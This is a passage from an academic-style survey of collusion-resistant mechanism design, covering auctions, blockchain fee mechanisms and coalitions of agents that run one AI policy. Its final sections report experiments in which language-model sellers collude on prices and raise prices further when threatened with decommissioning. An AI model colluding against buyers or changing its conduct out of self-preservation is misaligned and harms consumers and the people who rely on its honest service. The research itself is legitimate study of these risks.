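The coalition may still want a different decision, for example if the original mechanism uses a reserve price that sometimes leaves an object unsold. Let $V$ be the most the designer could earn without collusion, and $S$ the expected total surplus under the decision the coalition prefers. If the members need a profit of at least $R$ to reveal their types under this decision, the designer could have earned $S-R$ from it, so $S-R\le V$. After paying the designer $V$, the coalition has $S-V$ left. This is at most $R$, the amount it needs to get its members to reveal their types truthfully, and is usually less.

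Collusion is harder to prevent when participants' types are correlated. Che and Kim's method still works under fairly general conditions with three or more participants, but not with two. Laffont and Martimort found that preventing collusion between two participants leaves the designer worse off. *Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments* (Meng and Tian, 2014) reaches the same conclusion for a seller who charges two customers according to the quantities they buy.

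### Colluding on whether to take part

The model's timing also matters because each supplier must commit to the buyer's mechanism before the two can compare costs. If their costs are 0.8 and 0.9, the job costs at least 0.8 but the buyer pays only 2/3, so together they lose at least 0.13. Each agreed to take part because it expected at least to break even on average. If they could compare costs first, both would stay away.

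*Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) studies auctions in which bidders can collude both on their bids and on whether to take part. This limits how much money the seller can extract, but in some environments the bidders' private information still lets the seller earn as much as without collusion.

Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, reaches a less favourable result when bidders meet in many auctions. Such bidders care about their average profits, so an agreement does not have to appeal to them after they learn their values for a particular object. The seller does not know which agreements they can sustain and wants to maximise worst-case revenue. Wu finds that the seller should set one price for the whole group and auction the right to buy at that price among the bidders, who keep the money from this auction. This helps the seller because bidders who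 already do well without colluding accept fewer collusive schemes.

Suppose two bidders have independent values that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without collusion, the best auction has a reserve price of 0.5 and earns the seller 0.417 on average. A well-organised cartel would pay only the reserve price, reducing the seller's average revenue to 0.375. Wu's mechanism sets a price of 0.577, which at least one bidder is willing to pay two-thirds of the time, and earns 0.385 on average. Unlike Goldberg and Hartline's posted prices, this price applies to the group as a whole, so the object can still go to the bidder who values it most.

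### Efficient mechanisms that allow for coalitions

Green and Laffont's impossibility theorem assumes that the designer does not know who is colluding. If the designer does know, and nobody belongs to more than one coalition, a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism can treat each coalition as a single participant. In the town's decision, the first two people would then count as one participant with a value of 8. If they claimed 22, they would be pivotal and pay 10 for something worth 8.

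In 2012, Chen and Micali proposed asking participants who their partners are. As Hagen describes the approach, each participant belongs to a fixed coalition that the designer does not know, and reports it along with their preferences. The designer aims to make honest reports of both the best strategy for every coalition, whatever the others do. In an auction, colluders might admit their partnership because they gain nothing by hiding it. If the bidders with values of 10 and 8 declare that they are partners, they pay only the highest bid from outside their coalition, which is 3, and they could not have done better by rigging the bids. The seller loses revenue, but the object goes to the bidder who values it most. Asking would not work for the town's project, because the first two people could pose as strangers, each report +11, and get it for nothing.

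Safronov proposed another efficient mechanism in 2018, based on compensation between each pair of participants. The idea is easiest to see if people report one after another. Each report changes what everyone else expects from the final decision, and the person reporting pays those who lose and collects from those who gain. Suppose somebody who has reported a value of −10 faces a 20% chance that the project will go ahead, so they expect −2. If the next report raises the chance to 50%, their expectation falls to −5 and the person reporting pays them 3. If the last report makes the project certain, they receive another 5, which leaves them with the −2 they originally expected.

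If people's values are independent, a coalition therefore cannot change what honest outsiders get on average. The coalition gets the rest of the total surplus, which is highest when the decision is efficient, so it does best by reporting truthfully. But people must commit before they know how they will fare under this mechanism too. Someone who dislikes the project may expect to lose from the mechanism as a whole, and would rather stay out if that stopped the project.

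## Can blockchain fee auctions resist side contracts?

So far, we have assumed that whoever runs the mechanism follows its rules. In the auctions that blockchains use to sell space, the auctioneer may join the coalition. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. It grows one block of transactions at a time, and each block has limited space. Users bid to have a payment or trade recorded, and whoever produces the next block decides which transactions to include. Researchers call this producer the *miner*, although Ethereum, one of the two largest blockchains, now uses "stakers" instead. A *transaction fee mechanism* specifies which transactions should be included, what their users pay, and how much of this the miner receives.

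Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, describes how blockchain fee auctions differ from ordinary ones. The miner can leave out any bid and add fake ones at no cost. Payments can depend only on bids inside the block, because the ledger usually doesn't record losing bids. Miners and users can also easily make binding side contracts, because the blockchain can enforce them. But the designer gains an unusual tool, because the protocol can *burn* (destroy) part of a payment so that nobody receives it.

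### Two kinds of resistance

A fee mechanism is *user incentive-compatible* if it is strategy-proof for users when the miner follows the rules. It is *miner incentive-compatible* if the miner cannot earn more by leaving out bids or adding fake ones.

Roughgarden's third requirement is *off-chain-agreement proofness*, which concerns a coalition of the miner and all the users. Payments from users to the miner stay inside this coalition, so its joint utility is the total value of the included transactions minus the burned money. A mechanism meets the requirement if the coalition maximizes its joint utility when every user follows some simple bidding rule, such as "bid half your value", and the miner follows the mechanism.

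Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, instead require *c-side-contract-proofness*, which means that the miner and one to $c$ users cannot raise their joint utility by departing from honest behaviour, whatever the other users bid. Neither definition covers coalitions of users alone. Chung and Shi explain that users have trouble finding one another because they come and go, while the big miners are well known.

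Roughgarden's condition prevents participants from taking money from the protocol, while Chung and Shi's also prevents them from taking money from other users. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) gives two examples showing that neither condition implies the other when $c=1$.

In one auction, the highest bidders get slots for free. Suppose there are two slots and three users who value them at 10, 8 and 3. Honest bidding produces the highest possible total value, so the mechanism is off-chain-agreement proof. But the miner and the third user can take the second user's slot, in which case they gain 3 and the second user loses 8.

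In the other example, the price is 4 for up to ten users and 2 for eleven or more, and the protocol burns all payments. A miner and one user who add a fake eleventh bid save 2 on the user's own fee but pay 2 for the fake bid, so they gain nothing. But if ten users who each value a slot at 4 share the cost of the fake bid, they pay 22 in total instead of 40.

### Three auctions and a small block

Now suppose the block has three slots and the same three users want them.

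Bitcoin uses a first-price auction and gives the payments to the miner. This is not user incentive-compatible, because when a block has room for everyone, bids close to zero are enough. But the miner has no reason to cheat, since the highest bids earn the most money and fake bids earn none. The auction is also off-chain-agreement proof, because if everyone bids half their value, the users with the highest values get in and the protocol burns nothing.

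In a *second-price auction*, all included users pay the same price. On a blockchain, that price has to be the lowest bid in the block. With honest bids of 10, 8 and 3, everyone pays 3 and the miner earns 9. Roughgarden points out that the miner can replace the lowest bid with a fake bid of 8. The two remaining users then pay 8 each, and the miner earns 16.

The miner can do even better with the third user's help. If this user bids 8, the miner earns 24 and the user loses 5, so their joint utility rises from 9 to 19. The auction is therefore not side-contract-proof. It is still off-chain-agreement proof, because the gain of 10 comes entirely from the other two users.

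Ethereum switched from a first-price auction to a mechanism called *EIP-1559* in August 2021. Every user whose transaction is included pays a *base fee*, which depends only on earlier blocks. The protocol burns this fee, and users can add a tip for the miner. Blocks may be up to twice their target size. The base fee rises by 12.5% after a full block and falls by the same percentage after an empty one.

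If the base fee is 2, the block includes all three users' transactions, and each user pays 2 plus a negligible tip to cover the miner's costs. The base fee works like a posted price, so no user can gain by misreporting. A fake bid would cost the miner 2 without raising anyone else's payment. The coalition of everyone has joint utility $8+6+1=15$ and cannot improve on it, because each transaction adds its value minus 2. EIP-1559 is also side-contract-proof for every $c$ as long as the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee.

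### Why the protocol burns the base fee

Suppose the base fee is 5 and goes to the miner. The third user, who values a slot at 3, should stay out. But if the user pays 5 and the miner secretly refunds 3, the user gains 1 and the miner gains 2. If the protocol burns the base fee, the pair would lose 2 by including the transaction, so no refund can leave both better off.

Burning part of each bid in a first-price auction encourages side contracts. If the protocol burns half of each bid, a user who bids 6 gives the miner only 3. If the user instead bids almost nothing and pays the miner 4.50 privately, each is about 1.50 better off. They cannot avoid the base fee this way, because it does not depend on anything in the current block.

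EIP-1559 is no longer user incentive-compatible when demand exceeds block space. Suppose the base fee is still 2 but the block has only two slots. The third user can offer a tip of up to 1, and the other two have to offer slightly more than the third user does. The best tip now depends on other people's tips, as in a first-price auction.

Roughgarden's *tipless mechanism* fixes the tip in advance. Users can then bid honestly even when the block is full, but the miner cannot tell who values a slot most. If the miner leaves out the second user, that user could buy the third user's slot for 3 and both would gain, so the mechanism is not off-chain-agreement proof.

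| Mechanism | User incentive-compatible? | Miner incentive-compatible? | Off-chain-agreement proof? | Side-contract-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | No | Yes | Yes | Only if users bid their full values |
| Second-price | Almost, in large blocks | No | Yes | No |
| EIP-1559 with enough space | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-1559 with too little space | No | Yes | Yes | Only if users bid their full values |
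| Tipless with too little space | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Chung and colleagues count 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 that Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024, or about 2.3%.

### Why no mechanism passes every test

Chung and Shi prove that a mechanism can be user incentive-compatible and 1-side-contract-proof only if the miner earns nothing from fees. If block space is also limited, the mechanism cannot include any transactions.

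The proof for mechanisms without randomness resembles the argument about bribes, with the miner as the briber. If everyone else's bids are fixed, a strategy-proof mechanism gives a user a slot when their bid reaches some threshold, say 5, and charges them 5. The user does not care which bid above 5 they submit, so the miner's revenue must be the same for all such bids. Otherwise, the miner would pay the user to submit the most lucrative one. The same is true for bids below 5.

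The miner's revenue also cannot change at the threshold of 5. If the miner earned 1 more when the user got in, a user with a value of 4.90 would lose only 0.10 by bidding 5, and the miner could easily compensate them. If the miner instead earned 1 less, a user with a value of 5.10 could bid 4.90 for a similar bribe. The user's bid therefore cannot affect the miner's revenue, so lowering all bids to zero, one at a time, leaves the revenue unchanged. Nobody pays anything when all bids are zero, so the revenue must have been zero from the start.

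Limited block space rules out all other mechanisms. Suppose that, for some list of bids, a user who bids 5 gets a slot. If more users with values of 5.01 join than the block can hold, at least one of them is left out. The miner can ask this user to bid 5 in place of the original bidder and ignore all bids that were not on the original list. The user gains by getting a slot for at most 5, and the miner loses nothing because it earns nothing either way. This contradicts side-contract-proofness.

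Miners may still take part if they earn nothing from fees, because blockchains also pay them a fixed reward for each block. The second result is a more serious problem because real blocks have limited space.

The weaker condition of off-chain-agreement proofness does not help much. Gafni and Yaish (2024) show in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms* that when a block has a single slot, a deterministic off-chain-agreement-proof mechanism must sell it to the highest bidder, provided the bid covers a fixed amount to be burned. User incentive compatibility then requires the winner to pay the second-highest bid or the burned amount, whichever is higher. But miner incentive compatibility requires the payment to depend only on the winner's own bid, since the miner could otherwise raise the payment with a fake bid. Only a mechanism that never sells the slot meets both requirements.

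Gafni and Yaish prove that no randomised mechanism with all three properties can guarantee more than 84.2% of the highest possible joint utility. Even a lone bidder with an extremely high value would get the slot at most 91.4% of the time.

Chung and colleagues go further and rule out randomised mechanisms for blocks of any limited size, if users are supposed to bid their true values. The main idea is easiest to see if the whole coalition does best when everyone bids truthfully. Suppose a block has $k$ slots, $k$ users value them at 10, and one more user has a lower value. The last user never gets a slot, because the coalition gains more by giving it to someone who values it at 10. The miner could also replace the losing bid with any other losing bid without paying anything, so its size cannot affect the miner's revenue or the joint utility, and therefore cannot affect the winners' total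 gain.

If the losing bid is 9.99, winners have to pay at least 9.99, so they gain almost nothing. They must then also gain nothing if the losing bid is 1. Repeating the argument with fewer and fewer users at 10 shows that even a lone user gains nothing from a slot. But a lone user with a value of 10 could bid 5, pay at most 5 and gain whenever they got in, so the mechanism would not be user incentive-compatible.

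The 84.2% bound remains relevant despite this proof, because the two papers treat randomness differently. As Zhang, Park and Wu (2026) point out in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, Gafni and Yaish assume that a miner who adds or removes bids must still accept the prescribed lottery. In Chung and colleagues' model, the miner can see the result of the inclusion draw and then change the bids.

### Expensive lies, secret bids and uncertain rivals

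One way around these results is to drop the assumption that losing bids are free. On blockchains where users cannot withdraw a bid, a fake bid that loses in one block may be included in a later one, and its sender then has to pay. Chung and Shi's *burning second-price auction* uses this cost.

Suppose a block holds four bids of 10, 8, 3 and 2. The top two users get in and pay 3 each. The miner receives the sum of the two losing bids, which is 5, and the protocol burns the remaining 1. If the third user raises their bid to 7 to help the miner, the miner's revenue rises by 4. But the user may later have to pay 7 for something worth 3, and that loss of 4 would cancel the miner's gain.

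This version resists collusion between the miner and one user if they always expect the worst. To resist larger or more optimistic coalitions, the mechanism has to include fewer users and pick them at random. Suppose it considers the top 100 bids and must resist coalitions with up to five users, and liars expect to bear half of the worst-case cost. It can then include only ten of the 100.

Cryptography can also limit what the miner can do. In *multi-party computation*, a committee of miners computes the outcome jointly, and no small group of them can alter it. Chung and colleagues report that Shi, Chung and Wu (2023) used this technique to design a mechanism that is user and miner incentive-compatible and 1-side-contract-proof, even when space is limited. Shi, Chung and Wu also prove that resistance to a coalition of the miner and two users remains impossible, partly because anyone can still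 submit fake bids. *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Wu, Shi and Chung, 2023) adds the assumption that enough users are honest, which makes it possible to design auctions with asymptotically optimal miner revenue.

Another approach requires honesty to be best for users only on average, given their beliefs about others' values. Suppose two users compete for one slot, and their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, each would bid half their value. If users instead report their values and the winner pays half the reported value, honest reporting is best for a user who does not know the rival's report. A fake bid cannot raise the price, and the slot goes to the user who values it most.

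Gafni and Yaish used this approach in earlier work to design a mechanism that is off-chain-agreement-proof, but the simple version is not side-contract-proof. For example, if one user reports 0.4 and would pay 0.2, the miner would rather give the slot to a partner who values it at 0.3. Gafni and Yaish report that Chen and colleagues found a mechanism that is side-contract-proof when users are uncertain in this way. All these mechanisms lose their guarantee if users can see one another's bids before submitting their own, as they often can on public blockchains.

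### Threats outside the protocol

*Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) describes a weakness of EIP-1559 that appears even when blocks have plenty of space. The miner can announce that they will exclude anyone who does not pay them an entry fee. The miner earns nothing from honest behaviour, so they lose nothing by carrying out the threat.

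Suppose users' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 and the base fee is 2. If the miner charges a private entry fee of 4, only the 40% of users who value a slot at 6 or more will pay it. The miner then earns an average of 1.60 per user instead of zero. None of the earlier definitions rules this out. The miner submits no fake bids, and without the entry fee it would not profit from leaving users out. The joint utility of the miner and users does not rise, because the fee only moves money from users to the miner and keeps some users out.

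Ganesh and colleagues call a mechanism *off-chain influence-proof* if the miner cannot earn more by running a separate auction outside the protocol. One example is a second-price auction in which users encrypt their bids and the miner sets a minimum price before anyone can read them. Because the miner cannot see the bids, it cannot place a fake one just below the highest. It also has no reason to add a private fee, because it can already set the best minimum price. This mechanism is not miner incentive-compatible in the original sense, since the miner may want to use a fake bid as a minimum price. Ganesh and colleagues argue that this is harmless because users should still bid their true values.

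Their follow-up paper, *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025), shows that without encryption, the only deterministic mechanisms that resist off-chain influence and are simple for users and miners are posted prices that burn a carefully chosen amount. In the example, a protocol that charges 6 should burn 2 and give the miner 4. A miner who loses 2 to the burn on every transaction would choose a total price of 6 anyway, so a private fee or a general discount could only reduce their profit.

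This solution requires unlimited space and a protocol that knows the distribution of users' values. Ganesh and colleagues also construct randomised mechanisms for limited space, but describe them as complex and probably impractical.

The posted price is not side-contract-proof, because the miner keeps part of it and can secretly refund some of that to a user who values a slot at 5. Ganesh and colleagues prove in their first paper that, even with unlimited space and encryption, no mechanism that ever includes a transaction can be simple for users and miners, off-chain influence-proof and side-contract-proof all at once.

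### Colluders who do not trust each other

A secret refund is easy to arrange if the miner and the user belong to the same company, such as a cryptocurrency exchange that produces blocks and submits its own transactions, but it is harder between strangers. Ferreira and colleagues consider a miner who receives a price of 10 for a slot. A user who values the slot at 5 could pay 10 and get 6 back, leaving the miner with 4 and the user with a gain of 1. But a user who values it at 20 would then pretend to have a lower value and get the slot for 4 instead of 10.

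To avoid this, the miner could offer everyone the same refund, which amounts to cutting the price. Suppose the user's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 20. At a price of 10, the miner earns 5 on average. A refund of 5 would reduce this to 3.75, so the miner would not agree to it. If the protocol charged 15, however, the miner would earn only 3.75 without a refund, and both sides would gain from a refund of 5.

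Ferreira and colleagues prove that, with one user, the deterministic mechanisms that resist such self-enforcing agreements are posted prices that are not too high. The miner's revenue can then be anywhere from zero to the most that any posted price could earn. Under the stricter definitions, it must be zero. Their characterisation does not cover auctions with several competing users.

### Deviations that harm nobody

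Zhang and colleagues instead ask whether honest participants can be protected even if some coalitions profit. The loser of a second-price auction can raise the price the winner pays without becoming worse off, so strategy-proofness does not prevent it. *Rational harm-proofness* requires that any deviation that leaves the deviators at least as well off as honesty would makes no honest participant worse off. It is related to non-bossiness, but it also covers coalitions that include the miner and permits changes that help others.

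With a single miner and limited space, no mechanism can be user incentive-compatible, miner incentive-compatible and harm-proof against the miner and one user, and also give the miner positive revenue. These four properties conflict because the miner can leave out honest bids without losing any revenue. A mechanism can have any three of them.

If a committee of miners runs the auction and most of them are honest, all four properties are possible. Zhang and colleagues' mechanism posts a price and draws the winners at random from the users willing to pay it. The committee receives a fixed total if anyone wins, and the protocol burns the rest of the payments. The committee only has to keep its members from censoring bids and draw the random numbers after the bids are fixed, which does not require secret computation.

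Some coalitions can still profit under this mechanism, but only when no honest user is willing to pay the price of a slot. Suppose the price is 5, a committee of five miners receives 3 in total, and two of the miners collude with a user who values a slot at 4. If nobody else is willing to pay 5, the user can buy a slot at a loss of 1, and the two miners together receive 1.20. If another user is willing to pay, the committee receives its 3 anyway, and the coalition would only lose money by bidding.

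## Are participants who run the same AI policy a coalition?

So far, coalition members have had to find one another and agree on what to report. Participants who delegate their decisions to the same AI model do neither, but their reports may still change together. A *policy* is a fixed rule, such as a trained AI model, that maps a participant's type and observations to a report or bid. If everyone in a group runs the policy $\pi$, then participant $i$, with type $\theta_i$ and observations $o_i$, submits $\pi(\theta_i,o_i)$. A *policy-level deviation* replaces $\pi$ with another policy $\pi'$ for the whole group at once.

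A coalition can choose any combination of reports, but a deviation made by changing a shared policy can't give different roles to participants with the same type and observations, except by chance if the policy randomises. The answer also depends on whether anybody chooses the policy for its joint effect, which differs between three situations.

| Situation | Who optimises? | For whose benefit? | Can a user opt out? |
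|---|---|---|---|
| Copies expect one another to choose alike | Each copy | Its own user's | Yes, but the remaining copies may then treat that user differently |
| A vendor chooses one policy for all its users | The vendor | The vendor's, which depends on what users will pay | Yes, by refusing the policy or overriding it |
| Copies with separate instructions merely behave alike | Each copy, and nobody optimises the joint result | Its own user's | Yes, and the other copies carry on as before |

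### The best common strategy

In a symmetric game, all players have the same strategies and face the same payoffs. Let $u(s,t)$ be the payoff of a player who chooses $s$ when everyone else chooses $t$. It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose $s$ if

$$u(s,s)\ge u(t,s)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that ideal reasoners who face the same problem must reach the same answer, and should take this into account. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, states the resulting condition formally. *Superrational* players choose the best common strategy, an $s$ for which

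$$u(s,s)\ge u(t,t)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, superrational players cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both get 0. Without randomisation, exactly one driver swerves in every Nash equilibrium, but superrational drivers both swerve.

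A superrational player considers only deviations in which everybody changes strategy in the same way. No such deviation improves on mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. Fourny proves that superrational players always get at least what they could guarantee themselves. This is because everybody could play safe, which would give each player at least that amount, and the best common strategy can't be worse.

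The usual objection is that my choice does not cause my copy's choice, so defecting still gives me a higher payoff. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma the other player cooperates with probability $p_C$ if I cooperate and $p_D$ if I defect. My expected payoff is $2p_C-1$ from cooperating and $2p_D$ from defecting, so I should cooperate if $p_C-p_D>\tfrac12$. Causal decision theorists hold that the two probabilities must be equal because my choice has no effect on the other player. Evidential decision theorists let them differ because my choice is evidence of what a similar player will do. People who see the argument for cooperation may still reject it. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner regretfully defected when Hofstadter put a 20-player prisoner's dilemma to colleagues.

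### Equilibria between copies

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds evidential reasoning into a definition of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers changing strategy assumes that everyone else's strategy stays the same. An *embedded equilibrium* replaces this assumption with a probability distribution over how the players' policies may be related, for example as copies of one model. A player who considers an action that never occurs in the equilibrium uses this distribution to infer what the others would do if it did occur. Each player's policy must be a best response given these inferences.

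If the distribution allows only matching choices in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. A player who considers defecting infers that the twin would defect too, and so expects a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Moreno and Wooders' correlated strategies could not support mutual cooperation, because a player who ignores the mediator's instruction still expects the others to follow theirs.

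The definition takes the distribution as given, and the same two players would defect under a different one. Meulemans and colleagues also ask whether copies could discover that they are copies. In one of their models, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts by assigning probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a list. Because the agents always make the same choice, each round raises the probability they assign to the other being a copy.

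With these payoffs, they start cooperating once each thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. If $\alpha$ is 30%, this happens when the chance that a policy drawn from the list would have defected in every round so far falls below 3/7. If the chance never falls that low, they defect forever.

A designer who chooses the policy for both players causes both actions, and can only make both players cooperate or both defect. Even a strict causal decision theorist in that position would choose cooperation, without needing such reasoning.

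Cooperation is also possible without a common designer if policies can respond to how similar they are. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an early version of this idea, in which each player submits a computer program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Nobody gains by submitting anything else, but the players have to agree on every character of the program.

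*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) needs much less. Two principals each submit a policy, and the policies receive only a noisy measure of how different they are. In one example, a player gets 3 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if they defect themselves. Policy $i$ cooperates if the number it receives is at most its threshold $\theta_i$. That number is $|\theta_1-\theta_2|$ plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each player.

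If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9, its policy defects 20% of the time, which gains the principal 0.2. But the other policy then receives larger difference values and defects 10% of the time, which loses the principal 0.3. Setting both thresholds to 1 is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the principals. Each is free to submit a different policy, but the other policy's response deters them from doing so.

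Copies of the same policy don't become a coalition just because they could benefit from being one. With a suitable measure of similarity, principals can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they can secure against a hostile opponent, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. When two randomly initialised policies repeatedly learned to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting. They partly cooperated only after training that taught them to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies.

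Seeing a copy's behaviour may not be enough either. Kovarik and colleagues consider two agents who watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma and then play it for real. They still defect, since by then neither can influence the other. Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on down a chain that stops at random. An agent then can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and if it is simulated, another pair will see its choice and respond. The game becomes equivalent to an indefinitely repeated one, with the same opportunities for cooperation and extortion.

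### A vendor who has to sell the policy

Unlike the designer in the prisoner's dilemma, a vendor has to persuade people to use its policy. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) studies a developer who offers two competing firms the same pricing algorithm for a fixed fee. The algorithm can adjust prices to changes in demand that the firms can't track. A firm that declines the algorithm sets its own best price.

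Since both firms may buy the algorithm, one might expect the developer to make it charge cartel prices. In Harrington's numerical example, a firm that charges $p_1$ while its rival charges $p_2$ sells $a-p_1+0.6\,p_2$ units, where the demand level $a$ varies uniformly between 80 and 120. Each unit costs 10 to supply. The average price is 78.57 if the firms compete and 130 if they form a cartel.

Suppose the algorithm charged the cartel price. If both firms used it, each would earn about 5,840. But a firm that refused it could charge 94, take customers from its rival and earn 7,056, so neither firm would accept the algorithm even if it were free.

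The developer can charge at most the difference between what a firm earns with the algorithm and what it would earn by refusing while its rival uses it. This difference is largest when the average price is competitive, so the developer keeps the average at the competitive price of 78.57 and makes prices respond more strongly to demand. They range from about 54 to 104, compared with 64 to 93 if each firm had developed its own algorithm. A firm that refuses can't exploit these swings, because it knows only its rival's average price. A firm that accepts earns about 83 more than one that refuses, which is the most the developer can charge. Consumers are worse off because prices vary more around the same average.

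The firms' freedom to refuse the algorithm prevents a full cartel only because Harrington also restricts the vendor. The fee can't depend on the firms' profits, and the algorithm can't check whether the rival also uses it. Without the second restriction, the algorithm could charge the cartel price when both firms use it and compete when only one does. A firm would then gain nothing by refusing, and the vendor would in effect manage a cartel.

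Users may also override a policy after buying it. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let firms ignore the recommended prices. They are tempted to do so because the recommendations are too high for them individually when demand is strong and too low when it is weak. The vendor keeps them in line by threatening to deny them future service. The average price again stays at the competitive level. (Harrington discloses having worked for a defendant in litigation over such software.)

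In both models, the vendor maximises its own licensing profit. A vendor that acts for the firms instead can organise an ordinary cartel. Tenants and hotel guests in the United States have sued vendors and their clients over alleged agreements of this kind. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) develops a test for signs of an agreement in firms' decisions to adopt an algorithm. Evidence on actual prices is mixed. Harrington and Ortner cite one study that found both harm and benefit to competition in apartment rentals, and another that found harm in the German petrol market.

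A vendor can also influence prices without choosing the whole policy. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), people set up pricing rules on a dashboard like those that online sellers use, and pairs of rules then competed for 50 periods. Most of the design features tested, such as ready-made strategies and warnings about price wars, raised prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a tit-for-tat rule, which responds in kind to the rival's price. Participants could ignore these suggestions, but enough followed them to change market prices.

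### Copies that merely behave alike

If no vendor coordinates the users and the copies don't reason about one another, similar behaviour is weak evidence of a coalition. In *Beyond Independent Values*, Sheng and Guo (2026) had language-model agents bid for an advertising slot in a chatbot's answer. Each agent represented a different brand, but all saw the same conversation and demand signal. Across seven kinds of prompt and two models, the correlation between rivals' bids depended on the instructions, and was 0.78 when agents judged the conversation but 0.06 when their prompts told them to calculate.

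Even the high correlation came from common demand, not from an agreement. When a conversation is valuable to one brand, it is usually valuable to the others, so they all bid more. Correlated bids can help the seller. Sheng and Guo designed an auction that uses rivals' bids to estimate the winner's value, and it earned 6.2% more than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve price. Bidders who do collude may bid quite differently from each other, as in the ring at the start, where bidder 1 bids 10 and bidder 2 bids 3.

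High prices do not prove an agreement either. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) studies firms whose algorithms learn from experience which prices are profitable. If the algorithms happen to try only high prices while experimenting, they never learn that undercutting is profitable, and prices stay high. Economists call this *spurious* collusion. In *genuine* collusion, firms avoid undercutting because their rivals would punish them. Spurious collusion need not be an equilibrium, because a single firm could profit by abandoning its algorithm and undercutting the others.

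*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of sellers that all ran the same model with mixed groups of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers. Five sellers and five buyers traded for 30 rounds, and the sellers could message one another. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90.

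| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| All GPT-4.1 | 91.4 (89.6–93.2) | 603 (474–746) |
| Mixed | 89.4 (87.8–91.0) | 638 (452–812) |
| All Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6 (86.3–91.0) | 536 (463–613) |

Mixed groups were not always less collusive than groups that shared a model, and they had the highest average profit, although the intervals overlap widely. Instructions had a larger effect. The average price rose to 96.3 when the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with low margins. The experiment can't isolate the effect of sharing a model, because the two models also differ in how readily they compromise with buyers. The sellers could also talk to each other, so they could try to form a coalition in the ordinary way. But Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, found that language-model agents often planned in their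 messages to collude and then did not.

Behaving alike can prevent a group from achieving what a coalition could. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two resources, and a group completed all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. A coalition could assign each agent a resource, but if all nine follow the same strategy and randomise independently, they succeed at most 54% of the time. In one test, the researchers gave each agent a different random number. About as many agents chose A overall, but more groups split successfully than when all members saw the same number. Nine of the 24 groups completed every job.

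*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether separate agents find joint gains when their users' goals differ, comparing teams with one agent per user to a single coordinator serving everyone. Across 77 scenarios and four environments, the teams did worse in every environment. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows how much of the highest possible value each arrangement achieved.

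| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams were often passive. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Running the same model was not enough to make the agents act together. But the study measures only how well a group serves its own members, not whether copies would cooperate against a seller or another outsider, where the gains may be easier to find.

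The deficit also disappeared when the researchers changed every agent's instructions at once. In another environment, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3% when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The new instructions were a policy-level deviation that the agents did not have to negotiate.

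## Which guarantees survive when many participants run one AI policy?

A vendor can rewrite the instructions of copies that bid, vote or share costs, as the researchers did for the booking agents. Suppose a set $K$ of participants run the policy $\pi$ and everybody else reports honestly. The vendor chooses $\pi$ before the users learn their types, and each copy then sees only its own user's type. The users' average joint payoff is

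$$U_K(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\in K}u_i\big(f(\pi(\theta_K),\theta_{-K}),\theta_i\big)\Big],$$

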